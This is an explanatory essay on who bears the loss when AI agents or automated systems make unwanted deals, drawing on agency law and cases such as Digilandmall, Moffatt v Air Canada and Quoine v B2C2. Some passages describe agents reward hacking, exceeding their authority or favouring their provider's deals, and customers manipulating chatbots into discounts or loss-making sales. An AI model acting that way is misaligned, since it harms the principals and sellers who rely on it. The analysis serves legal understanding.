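# When an AI agent transacts against its principal's intent: who bears the loss

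## What happens in law when an automated transaction goes wrong

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that takes actions toward a goal without asking a person to approve each one. People and firms now use these agents to buy and sell. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a survey by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank, describes several for consumers. OpenAI added a checkout to its chatbot, Perplexity gave paying users a similar feature, and Amazon's "Buy For Me" tool buys goods from other merchants by sending them the customer's payment and address details. Sometimes an agent makes a deal its user did not want. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) recounts a real case in which a shopping agent paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs.

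The law that determines who bears the loss when an automated transaction goes wrong is mostly older than the technology. It consists of the rules on contracts, mistakes and people who act for others, supplemented by later statutes on electronic commerce and card payments.

### The parties

The principal is the person or firm the agent transacts for. The deployer is whoever puts the agent into use, and the provider is the company that builds or supplies the agent or its underlying model. The counterparty is the other party to the deal, which for a shopping agent is the seller. A payment firm, such as a bank or card company, moves the money and can sometimes reverse the payment.

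One company often fills several of these roles. A firm that runs its own purchasing agent is both deployer and principal. When a company offers a shopping agent to the public, the company is the deployer and its customers are the principals. If the company also trained the model, it is the provider too. A retailer whose assistant buys the retailer's goods for a customer is both deployer and counterparty, which gives it an interest in a high price.

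Other firms may have helped make the provider's system. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, divides the process of making an AI system into seven steps, from collecting training data to monitoring the finished product. A separate company may carry out each step, or one company may do most of them, and the companies may be in different countries. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, guidance from the UK's competition regulator, the CMA, tells businesses that they are as responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if someone else designed it. The guidance concerns consumer protection law, where the sanctions are fines and possibly compensation. It does not settle who must pay under a particular contract.

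### One chair or forty

Suppose a buyer asks an agent for one office chair at no more than $300.

In version A the agent orders 40 chairs at $280 each, for $11,200. In version B it buys one chair at $295 when an equally good chair costs $240.

Both versions are deviations, meaning transactions that depart from what the principal wanted. Version A is an obvious deviation, because an outsider who looked at this buyer and this order would see that something had gone wrong. Version B is a plausible deviation, because the agent stayed within its limit and the purchase looks ordinary, though the buyer is $55 worse off.

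The same forty chairs could have been ordered for several reasons. The simplest is a malfunction, in which a page fails to load and the software keeps resubmitting the order. Another is an incomplete instruction. If the buyer had typed "chairs for the office, under $300 each", an order for forty might have been a fair reading. People leave most of what they want unsaid, and Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, describe the resulting gap between a person's true preferences and the objective the machine receives. They use an example from OpenAI researchers, in which an agent told to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake buys a plane ticket to Japan.

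Sometimes the instruction is clear but the agent pursues a substitute for the real goal. The Law Commission uses the computer science term "reward hacking" for when a system optimises an outcome in a way its developers did not intend. If training had taught the agent to treat a low unit price as success, and the $280 price applied only to bulk orders, an order for forty chairs would score well. The substitute goal may also serve someone else. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and chooses the higher price because the company behind the agent has an arrangement with that seller. Version B could easily have the same cause.

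Outsiders can also manipulate an agent by feeding it text that it treats as an instruction or as a good reason to act differently. Desai and Riedl note that when the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, customers talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and selling goods at a loss.

Lawyers would add that the agent in version A exceeded its authority, since the buyer allowed one chair. An act exceeds authority if it goes beyond what the principal allowed, whatever the cause, so this category can overlap with any of the others. An agent can also exceed its authority without any malfunction or interference, by treating a limit as one consideration among several.

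A seller usually sees only the order, and an order for forty chairs looks the same whether it resulted from a bug or from manipulation by an outsider. The cause matters more when the buyer tries to hold someone responsible. A bug suggests that the provider is responsible, while a bad instruction suggests that the buyer is. Manipulation suggests that the outsider is responsible, but the outsider may be hard to find or may be the seller.

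### Authority when the agent is human

The common law developed rules for when a principal must honour an agent's agreements long before software could make purchases, when agents were people. Those rules depend largely on two kinds of authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of US agency law, defines both.

An agent has actual authority when, at the moment of acting, the agent reasonably believes from what the principal has said or done that the principal wants the agent to act that way. Authority therefore extends beyond the principal's literal words. Desai and Riedl give the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a $150 courier when others charge $100 and $75. This choice is probably within the assistant's authority,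 because the task is urgent and the boss did not mention price. A principal who grants wide discretion is bound by the agent's reasonable acts within it, even if the principal later regrets granting it.

The result would be much the same if a human assistant had bought the chair in version B. The buyer set a ceiling of $300 and the assistant stayed under it, so the buyer owes the seller $295. If the assistant had taken a commission from the seller, the buyer could bring a claim against the assistant for disloyalty, because an agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit from the position. That claim would not by itself cancel the sale.

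For thirty-nine of the chairs in version A, a human assistant would have no actual authority. The seller may still hold the buyer to the order through apparent authority, which exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. Deborah DeMott illustrates this in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* with a 1917 case about Thomas Edison's recording company. The company allowed its agent to hire singers only if their pay depended on each recital's revenue, but the agent hired them for unconditional fees, as was normal in the music business. The singers did not know about the limit, and the company had to pay.

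An agent's own claims are not enough to create apparent authority. Under *Apparent Agency*, the Ninth Circuit's model instruction for federal juries, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Diana Stern and Greenwood give the example of a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may sign for new products. Her apparent authority comes from the owner's having made her manager, since her word alone would not be enough. DeMott describes a scrap buyer who ran up more than $115,000 in invoices and whose email address carried another company's name. The court held that the address did not give him apparent authority to bind that company, because otherwise every night watchman with a company email account would have authority to buy railcars for the company.

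So the buyer's firm would probably owe the seller for forty chairs if it had made the assistant its purchasing manager, but probably not if the assistant merely had a company email account. These rules protect commerce as well as sellers because, as Desai and Riedl point out, nobody would risk dealing with an agent if principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest.

The human agent may also have to pay in either case. In Riedl and Desai's example, an assistant with a $100 limit spends $150 and owes the $50 if the overspending was beyond the assistant's authority. If the principal is not bound, the seller can sue the agent, because the law treats people who act for others as promising that they have the authority to do so.

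### Why software cannot pay

If a program replaces the assistant, that payer disappears. The law recognises only persons as debtors, which includes humans, companies and governments but not software. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), reporting a law firm's analysis of US law, says that an AI system cannot own property or incur obligations, so it would have nothing to pay with if a court ordered it to. English law reaches the same result. *FutureProof* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, took the view in July 2026 that AI has no legal personality and cannot be liable in its own right.

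According to DeMott, the common law treats a program that transacts by itself as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. If it malfunctions, even in ways that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the user faces the same consequences as with any other faulty instrument. In one respect, this leaves the user worse off than an employer. If a junior clerk orders forty chairs, the firm can sometimes argue that the clerk had no actual or apparent authority, but on DeMott's view it can't argue this when its software places the order, because the order came from its own equipment.

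An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that the law should instead treat sufficiently sophisticated programs as legal agents of their principals, so that a large body of settled rules would apply and protect both users and the people they deal with. The buyer in version A would gain because it could argue that the program exceeded its authority. The seller could be worse off, because it could not recover its loss from a program with no assets as it could from a human agent who overstepped. The proposal would therefore protect sellers as well as the existing rule does only if an insurer or a fund stood behind the software. Desai and Riedl object more broadly that legal personality for software would bring liability shields with it and weaken accountability. Neither English nor US law has adopted the proposal.

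The fear of having to pay helps keep human agents within their instructions, but it cannot deter a program, which has no money of its own. Noam Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual remedies for wayward agents, will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions people cannot interpret. Any financial pressure has to fall on the people and companies around the software. Stern and Greenwood suggest that the company offering a shopping agent might itself count as the customer's legal agent, although much would depend on its terms of service.

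### Attribution, avoidance and recourse

Who ultimately bears the loss depends on three questions: whose act the transaction was, whether the parties can undo it, and whether whoever has lost money after that can recover it from someone else. Lawyers call the first question attribution and the second avoidance. The third can be called recourse.

Attribution means treating a system's action as the action of a particular person. The model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, applies whatever attribution procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to perform such actions, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Under such a rule, both chair orders are attributed to the buyer.

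Attributing the order to the buyer does not by itself mean that the buyer must pay, because the same article of the model law leaves the legal consequences of attribution to other rules. This makes sense because attribution establishes only that the buyer, and not the software or a stranger, placed the order, and the law sometimes releases people from orders they placed by mistake. A buyer who personally typed 40 instead of 1 would clearly have placed the order but might still escape the contract.

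Avoidance unwinds the contract, so the seller takes the chairs back and returns the money. One ground for it is unilateral mistake, a serious mistake by one party that the other knew of or should have known of. Some electronic commerce statutes also let an individual undo certain errors if the website or program gave no chance to correct them. The buyer in version A has a real argument for avoidance, though a dealer that regularly fills bulk orders may reply that it noticed nothing odd about forty chairs at the normal price. The buyer in version B has almost no argument, because the seller saw one customer buy one chair at the listed price.

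Avoiding a contract shifts the loss from one party to the other. Suppose the buyer in version A must keep all forty chairs. The thirty-nine unwanted chairs cost $10,920, and if they would resell for $180 each, the buyer loses $3,900. If the contract is avoided, the buyer loses little, but the seller bears the freight and handling costs and has perhaps turned away another sale. Either party may then want to pass its loss on.

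The buyer may have recourse against several parties, including the deployer and the provider, under a contract or under law that applies without one. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) lists negligence, product liability and misrepresentation among the routes the UK taskforce considers open. The Law Commission observes, however, that a claimant in negligence must show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, which is hard when nobody knows why the system did what it did. It is also often unclear which firms in a long supply chain owe the claimant any duty, and providers write disclaimers into their terms. The Commission calls the worst outcome a "liability gap", where no person is liable for what the system did, but adds that a gap is not always a defect, since the law also leaves much human-caused harm uncompensated.

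Businesses that expect to trade through software can settle much of this in advance. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* call for the parties to agree on attribution, validity, enforceability and the allocation of risk, because agreeing whose act an order is would not settle whether it is valid and enforceable or who bears the risk.

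A consumer's quickest recourse may be the payment firm. Riedl and Desai expect card chargebacks, in which the card company reverses a payment, to deal with many wrong purchases, though whether the card rules cover an agent's mistake is a separate question. Even a generous rule may do little for a deviation like version B, because the buyer would have to find out that the $240 chair existed and then show why the agent passed it over, to recover $55.

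## Two sellers and their systems: Digilandmall and Air Canada

Sellers' automated systems can also make deals that nobody at the company wanted. In Singapore in 2003, Digilandmall's website sold office printers for less than 2% of their price, and the company did not have to deliver them. In Canada in 2022, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that the airline did not offer, and the airline had to pay. The results are consistent because each depended on what the buyer knew.

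### Printers at S$66

Digilandmall.com sold computer equipment through its own website and another that it ran for Hewlett Packard. Its products included a colour laser printer for businesses, priced at S$3,854 before tax. On the afternoon of 8 January 2003, staff of a related company held a training session on a new tool for changing many prices at once. Their practice template contained invented prices but a real product number. In the Singapore High Court's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2004), the trial judge, V K Rajah, found that an employee had uploaded this template to a live website instead of the test site. The software immediately copied the entries to the other websites. Both of Digilandmall's sites then listed the printer as "55" at a price of S$66.

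Nobody at the company noticed for almost five days. At about 9.15 a.m. on 13 January a customer rang to ask whether the price was right, and the company took the listing down. By then 784 people had placed 1,008 orders for 4,086 printers. The company told them all that it would not deliver, and only six of them went to court.

The six were friends, all graduates, who had ordered 1,606 printers between about 2 and 4.30 that morning. They would have paid S$105,996 for goods with a market value of S$6,189,524. All six said they had thought the price was a good deal and not a mistake. Much of the evidence against them came from their own messages and internet searches.

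| Buyer | Printers ordered | Evidence of what he knew |
|---|---|---|
| Chwee Kin Keong, former banker | 100 | A friend told him that the price looked like an error and that the printer sold for S$3,000 to S$4,000 |
| Tan Wei Teck, tax accountant | 180 | Found a normal price of about S$3,000 online; swore that he had wondered about a mistake, then disowned the statement at trial |
| Mark Yeow, network marketer | 760 | Found a normal price of about US$2,000 before his first order |
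| Ow Eng Hwee, internet entrepreneur | 136 | Found the same US$2,000 price; conceded that the description "55" had struck him as "weird" |
| Malcolm Tan, lawyer | 100 | Looked for the model online; advised Tan Wei Teck that a confirmed order was binding |
| Yeow Kinn Oei, accountant | 330 | Left the orders to his brother, Mark Yeow |

Chwee's messages were the most damaging. When his friend said somebody had probably posted the wrong price, he replied "damn don't tell me they realised their error already". He said he would buy as many as he could, and suggested suing if the seller refused to deliver. After placing his order, he emailed 54 friends and business contacts to say he did not know whether the price was an error, but there was no harm in trying.

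The buyers' lawyers described the chat as banter and the email as loose late-night wording. They also argued that the group had been too busy calculating profits to think about mistakes. Rajah replied that calculating the profit on a printer requires finding out what it is worth, and that anyone who did so would notice the mistake at once. He also questioned Malcolm Tan's claim that he had thought the model was obsolete, asking what Tan would have done with a hundred obsolete commercial printers.

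Digilandmall also argued that no contracts had been formed, because its automatic confirmation emails said "call to enquire" beside the printer's availability. Rajah held that the emails were plain acceptances, and that it made no difference that software had generated them, because the system was Digilandmall's and Digilandmall had programmed it. On appeal, both sides accepted that each confirmed order was, on its face, a contract. Since the software's acceptances were attributed to Digilandmall, it could escape the contracts only by having them avoided.

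### Actual knowledge and sharp practice

A party who makes a mistake is normally bound by the contract. Courts look at what the two sides appeared to agree, because commerce would be too uncertain if private intentions could undo a deal. In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal explained the exception for unilateral mistake, which is that someone who knows the other side has made an error can't claim that they agreed. The court then set out two tests, one from the common law and one from equity, the more flexible body of rules that English courts developed to soften the common law.

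At common law, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term, such as price, and the other actually knew of the mistake. The law treats a void contract as if it had never existed, which can hurt people who had no part in the deal. If Mark Yeow had received his printers and resold one to a shop, the shop would have acquired no rights under his purchase, even if it knew nothing of the mistake.

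In equity, a court can set the contract aside if the buyer had constructive knowledge of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Constructive knowledge means that a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have known of the mistake. Deliberately keeping quiet about a suspected error can count as unconscionable. The contract is voidable, so it stands until the court sets it aside, and the court can attach conditions or protect outsiders who have since acquired rights in good faith.

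At trial, Rajah had thought that constructive knowledge of a mistake was enough to make a contract void at common law. He doubted that equity should have any role, since the English Court of Appeal had recently rejected a similar equitable power over mistakes that both parties share. The Singapore Court of Appeal disagreed on both points. It was mainly concerned about third parties, who lose any rights that depend on a contract when it is void. It thought they should not suffer merely because a buyer ought to have known of the mistake.

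The court added that, under the equitable test, a person's conduct can be unconscionable only in light of what that person actually knew, and that the parties to a contract owe each other no duty of care. The test is therefore aimed at buyers who suspect an error and order anyway, and a buyer who carelessly fails to notice one may keep the bargain.

Buyers might try to defeat the common-law test by taking care not to find out about a mistake. Courts call this wilful blindness, or Nelsonian knowledge, and treat someone who shuts their eyes to the obvious as having actual knowledge, provided they had a real reason to suppose there was a mistake. Judges may also infer what a buyer knew from what a reasonable person would have known. If they conclude that the buyer was probably aware of the error, they can treat that as actual knowledge. The court acknowledged that this brings actual and constructive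 knowledge close together in practice.

The leading authority on mistakes of this kind is *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, an English case from 1939 about hare skins. The sellers offered 30,000 Argentine skins at a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The parties had earlier negotiated per piece, as was usual in the trade. According to a digest of the case, a piece was worth about a third as much as a pound, so the buyer would have got roughly three skins for the price of one. The judge refused to enforce the deal because the buyer "could not reasonably have supposed" that the offer expressed what the sellers intended. Canadian judges have cited the case as authority that constructive knowledge is enough. The Singapore appeal judges thought the quoted phrase only described how the English judge concluded that this buyer actually knew of the mistake.

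All six printer buyers lost, but the case against some was stronger than against others. On appeal, Chwee no longer disputed that he had known of the mistake. Ow had checked a second website and later telephoned the seller to confirm his orders. The appeal judges had a "slight reservation" about whether he actually knew of the mistake, but they let the finding stand. They said he had certainly suspected a mistake and could have waited until morning to ask, so equity would have undone his purchases anyway. Without that equitable test, a buyer like Ow might have won before a more cautious trial judge.

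Yeow Kinn Oei's brother woke him with the news, and Yeow did not say how many printers he wanted. His limited involvement did not help him, because he had made his brother his agent and the law treated his brother's knowledge as his own. People who leave their shopping to software are in a similar position, except that it is unclear what a program can know. Singapore's courts had to face this problem in Quoine v B2C2, where two trading programs dealt with each other.

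Digilandmall's own carelessness did not defeat its defence of mistake. Most mistakes involve some carelessness, and the appeal court treated it as one factor to weigh in equity. However, the company recovered only two-thirds of its trial costs because all its other arguments had failed.

The tests give a clearer answer for the buyer whose agent ordered forty chairs instead of one. The mistake was the buyer's, so the buyer would have to prove what the dealer knew. That would be hard against a dealer used to bulk orders, but much easier if the dealer rushed the delivery out before anyone could cancel, knowing that the customer worked alone from a spare bedroom. The buyer who overpaid by $55 for one chair would have no claim in mistake, because the agent made no mistake about the terms, and Rajah made clear that a bad bargain is not a ground for relief.

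### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the chatbot's reply, a customer who had already travelled could still get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but the policy on that page did not allow requests after the trip.

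Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the refund on 17 November. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words", but the airline would not pay. Moffatt then brought a claim in British Columbia's small-claims tribunal.

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why it thought this was the law. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), attribute to the airline a claim that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but this was Rivers's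 description of the argument's effect. The airline's own argument went further in one way, since it would also have excused the company for information given by its human staff.

Rivers held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Like DeMott, he treated the program as the company's own equipment, so he did not need to ask whether it was an agent or what authority it had.

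Rivers decided the claim under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which compensates people who lose money by relying on someone else's careless and inaccurate statement. Moffatt had to prove five things. First, Air Canada had to owe a duty of care, which it did because it was selling a service to a consumer. Second, the statement had to be untrue or misleading, and the airline's own policy page showed that it was. Third, the airline had to have been careless. Rivers found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate or explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Fourth, Moffatt's reliance had to be reasonable, and it was, because a customer had no way of knowing that the policy page was right and the chatbot wrong. Fifth, the reliance had to cause a loss. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute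 at full fare.

An employee had told Moffatt by telephone that the bereavement fare was about C$380 each way. Rivers added taxes and charges to that figure and awarded the difference between the result and what Moffatt had paid, C$650.88. With C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, the total was C$812.02. The award should probably have been slightly higher, because the two tickets cost C$794.98 and C$845.38, or C$1,640.36 together, but Rivers worked from C$1,630.36.

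A better-prepared company might have done better on two points. Air Canada relied on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant text, so Rivers held that it had not proved any contractual defence. He did not say that such a term would have failed. The airline also gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used or how it kept the answers accurate. Negligence requires a lack of reasonable care, so a company that could show thorough testing and prompt correction could at least argue that it had been careful, even if its customer was just as badly misled.

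The decision binds no other court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written evidence without an oral hearing. Within days, the law academic Steve Hedley emailed a mailing list for private-law scholars, calling it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially (Hedley, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024) took it more seriously but still saw only an incremental step from earlier cases that held people liable for their pre-programmed tools. The decision has nonetheless had more influence than its status would suggest. *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, written by lawyers at a South African firm in October 2026 (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026), takes the decision as its starting point.

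### What the buyer believed

Neither seller could avoid liability by blaming its software. Digilandmall won because the people suing it had recognised the error. Moffatt had reasonably believed Air Canada's chatbot, so the airline had to pay him.

The outcomes would have been much the same if the claimants had swapped legal theories. The printer buyers could not have won for negligent misrepresentation, because nobody reasonably relies on a price they suspect is wrong, and S$66 for a S$3,854 printer does not look like an ordinary promotion. If the chatbot's answer had been a term of Moffatt's contract, the airline could not have escaped liability by pleading unilateral mistake, because Moffatt neither knew of the error nor had reason to suspect it. Airlines do offer bereavement fares, and a 90-day deadline with a form to fill in looks like a rule an airline would make.

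Contract and negligent misrepresentation give different answers for a customer who should have spotted the error but honestly did not. If the wrong figure was a term of a contract, a seller in Singapore must honour it, because the customer did nothing improper. If the figure was only information, the misrepresentation claim fails because the customer's reliance was unreasonable. So whether the seller is liable to this customer may depend on whether its system quoted a price and took the order or only described a discount. Canadian courts may narrow this difference, since they have been more willing than Singapore's to undo a contract when the customer should have known of the mistake.

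For a company deciding where to spend money on checking its system, absurd errors are therefore less dangerous than they look, and less expensive than believable ones, at least if the company acts before innocent people have relied on them. Digilandmall's website showed the same wrong price to everybody, and a single phone call from a customer exposed it. A chatbot can give a different wrong answer in each private conversation, and customers have no reason to call about an answer that sounds right.

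### Later disputes

Sellers' AI systems have since caused more disputes, but the best-known ones of 2026 were reported in the news and on an internet forum, and none led to a ruling.

Zack Giacomelli wanted to sell his 2021 BMW X3 back to the dealership, BMW Toronto, and exchanged texts with its chatbot, "Quinn". Quinn offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on the car. According to the motoring site The Autopian, he then asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and invited him to come in that afternoon. Moments later a salesperson called to withdraw the offer and told him that Quinn was a chatbot. Giacomelli had not known this, according to The Drive, and the dealership was willing to pay C$20,000 at most. The chatbot had apparently confused his loan balance with the purchase price. The dealership reinstated the original offer after the broadcaster CBC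 contacted it, according to *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) in the trade magazine Canadian Auto Dealer, so no court had to decide the dispute.

Giacomelli's position was closer to Moffatt's than to the printer buyers'. An offer some C$7,000 too high for a used car is generous but believable, especially from a dealer that had the car in its own workshop. His case was weaker on whether he had a contract, because a counteroffer normally ends the original offer and the dealership withdrew before anyone signed anything. He might also have struggled to show a loss from relying on the texts, since he still had the car.

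A British dispute from February 2026 is known only from an anonymous Reddit post in which a shop owner asked for legal advice. According to the technology site dev.ua's summary of the post, a customer persuaded the shop's chatbot to give a 25% discount, bargained it up to 80%, and placed an order worth about £8,000. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. An article on the case, *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that courts should apply the ordinary rules of apparent authority and hold businesses to what their chatbots tell customers.

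That argument would work well for a customer who asked about a discount and got a believable answer. It is weaker here because the customer's belief must be traceable to the owner's conduct, and this owner had installed the chatbot to help people navigate the site and to record orders and contact details. A customer who has just talked the chatbot up from a 25% discount to 80% has good reason to doubt that the shop would agree. Under the Singapore tests, the owner would then have a strong case for undoing the sale, although a court would want to see the whole conversation.

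In June 2026 a court held Google responsible for what its AI summaries tell users. TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026) reports that Google would challenge the judgment on the grounds that most summaries are accurate and the case concerned isolated errors. Because the ruling was about search summaries rather than a seller's promise, it does not settle when a shop must honour a discount.

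Ordinary errors may matter more to shops. In March 2026 the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths drew attention when its AI agent got prices wrong. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) explains that language models generate answers from patterns in their training data and have no access to current prices unless someone connects them to a live database. If that connection is weak, the system can quote an old price. An old price is often close to the current one, so a shopper has no reason to question it, and the shop will find it hard to argue that the shopper knew it was wrong.

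## Quoine v B2C2: the majority's rule for deterministic programs

The printer buyers and Jake Moffatt were people, so the courts could ask what they had believed. On 19 April 2017, two programs made a series of trades on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price, and no human knew about them until afterwards. The exchange, Quoine, cancelled the trades. B2C2, the company that had profited from them, sued and won at trial in the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019). In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the appeal court upheld most of that decision. Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, wrote for four of the five judges. The fifth, Lord Mance, dissented because he thought any human would have seen at once that something had broken.

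Both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. The majority framed its rule for programs of that kind.

### From a password change to a price of 10 bitcoin

Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded bitcoin, ether and ordinary currencies with each other. Quoine also traded there as a market maker, continually offering both to buy and to sell and earning the gap between the two prices. Its chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, estimated that it made about 98% of the market-making trades on the exchange. Software called the Quoter Program collected prices from other exchanges and used them to generate Quoine's orders.

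On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the login passwords for several critical systems and forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. This should have triggered an error message, but these messages were turned off, and Quoine did not notice the problem for six days.

Old orders stayed on the order book, the exchange's list of open offers to buy and sell. Few people were trading ether for bitcoin that week, but each trade used up an order that Quoine was no longer replacing. By late on 19 April the book was, in Lozada's words, "abnormally thin".

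The thin book caused trouble for two customers trading with ether borrowed from Quoine, the firm Pulsar Trading Capital and the trader Yu Tomita. The exchange constantly checked whether such borrowers could repay by calculating the cost of buying back the ether from the sell orders on its own book. Suppose a trader borrows 100 ether at a price of 0.04 bitcoin each, so buying them back should cost 4 bitcoin. If the cheap sell orders are gone and the rest average 0.10, the exchange calculates a cost of 10 bitcoin and records a loss of 6, even though ether still costs 0.04 everywhere else.

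When a borrower's collateral looked too small, the exchange closed the position without asking the borrower. It bought ether on the borrower's behalf with a market order, which specifies no price and fills at the best price on the order book.

The exchange began closing Pulsar's position at 11.31 p.m. GMT. It bought the cheapest ether first, at about 0.039 bitcoin, and moved to higher prices until it had filled Quoine's last old order, at 0.042. It then filled other traders' orders at prices from 0.05 to 1. At 11.52 p.m. B2C2 placed sell orders at 9.99999 and 10 bitcoin. No cheaper orders were left, so the exchange bought from B2C2. It began closing Tomita's position a minute later.

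B2C2 was an English market maker that traded on 15 exchanges. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its trading software. The software set prices from the best 20 orders on each side of an exchange's book, ignoring very small ones. It would have stopped if there were no usable orders, and Boonen wanted it to run day and night without supervision, so he supplied fallback prices, or "deep prices", for an empty book. For ether, these were 10 bitcoin when selling and 0.00001 bitcoin when buying.

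B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.5 bitcoin in these trades. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth 12.4 bitcoin. By the dollar benchmarks in B2C2's software, $50 per ether and $1,200 per bitcoin, it sold about $15,000 of ether for $3.7 million.

The exchange debited more than 3,000 bitcoin from Pulsar, which had only 13.5 in its account and could not pay. At the market rate, 13.5 bitcoin would have covered all the ether B2C2 sold that night, including Tomita's share. The exchange did not check whether a customer could afford a forced purchase, which Lozada admitted was poor design. He also agreed under cross-examination that the exchange had matched the orders as designed.

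Both programs had done what their programmers wrote them to do. B2C2's program offered to sell at its fallback price because the order book was empty, and the exchange's program bought at the best available price because the borrowers seemed unable to repay. The Quoter Program had failed, but it was not involved in the trades.

### The cancellation and the missing clause

Lozada learned of the trades the next day and, with strong encouragement from Pulsar, cancelled them and reversed the payments. By then B2C2's software had automatically sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges.

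B2C2 sued Quoine, not Pulsar or Tomita, for breaching the exchange's terms of use. Those terms made an action "irreversible" once the exchange had filled an order and notified the user. Quoine argued that this restricted only its customers. Menon disagreed because the word was unqualified and the surrounding sentences limited Quoine's own liability, so the passage plainly dealt with Quoine's position too.

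Four weeks before the trades, Quoine had also put a Risk Disclosure Statement on its website, which seemed to fit the situation much better. In it, Quoine warned that its system might produce an "aberrant value" for a price, and that Quoine might then cancel the transaction. The terms of use also allowed Quoine to change them "with or without providing notice".

Neither court accepted that the cancellation clause had become part of the contract. The terms of use said that Quoine would post or email changes, and that customers who kept using the platform afterwards would be treated as having accepted them. Menon reasoned that this made sense only if customers could find out that the terms had changed. Quoine had only uploaded a new document under a separate link. The document looked like a summary of risks, and nothing on the site told customers to read it together with the terms of use.

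The majority thought the clause would not have helped Quoine in any case. They read it as covering a price that the exchange's system had miscalculated, so that it differed from what the customer intended. B2C2's price was the one Boonen had chosen, and the borrowers' orders were to buy at the best price available. The trial judge, by contrast, would have found the clause clear enough to enforce if it had been part of the contract.

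Quoine also asked the courts to imply a power to reverse abnormal trades that resulted from a system error. Judges imply a term only where the parties left a gap, and this contract left none because it described trades as "irreversible". Lozada wanted to give evidence that stock exchanges and rival cryptocurrency exchanges cancel clearly erroneous trades, but the Singapore International Commercial Court struck it out as irrelevant because those exchanges had written the power into their rules. Quoine added the power to its own rules in September 2017, five months after the trades.

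Quoine would probably have won if it had properly adopted a suitably worded clause. Without one, it had to argue that the trades were invalid because of a mistake.

### How two programs make a contract

The trades were contracts between B2C2 and the two borrowers, and Quoine only provided the platform. Quoine was therefore relying on other people's mistake about contracts it was not a party to. Neither side disputed that it could do this, and Menon assumed that it could without deciding the point.

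He first considered how a contract forms when neither side knows about it. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a 1971 English case about a car park ticket machine, Lord Denning held that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting money in. No employee has to know that a particular customer has arrived.

*Software Solutions Partners*, an English case from 2007, involved a more complicated machine. Insurers gave a software firm their criteria for accepting customers. When a broker entered a customer's details, the software calculated quotes, decided whether the risk met an insurer's criteria, and issued a policy if the customer agreed. The court held that the policy bound the insurer even while the insurer did not know about it, because the insurer had in effect invited brokers to make contracts through the software.

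Menon applied the same reasoning to trading programs. The contract forms when one program accepts the other's offer, even if nobody knows beforehand whether there will be a contract or on what terms. People who trade this way have agreed to abide by what the programs do, at least within their programmed limits.

### A wrong term or a wrong assumption

The common-law test from Digilandmall requires a mistake about a fundamental term of the contract. The majority held that a mistake about the circumstances in which a party makes the contract is not enough.

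The distinction comes from *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer agreed to buy oats from a farmer after seeing a sample. The trainer wanted old oats, and these were new. The sale was binding if the farmer merely realised that the trainer took the oats for old ones, because that was a mistake about the oats. But if the farmer realised that the trainer thought he was being promised old oats, there was no agreement, because the trainer was mistaken about what the farmer was promising.

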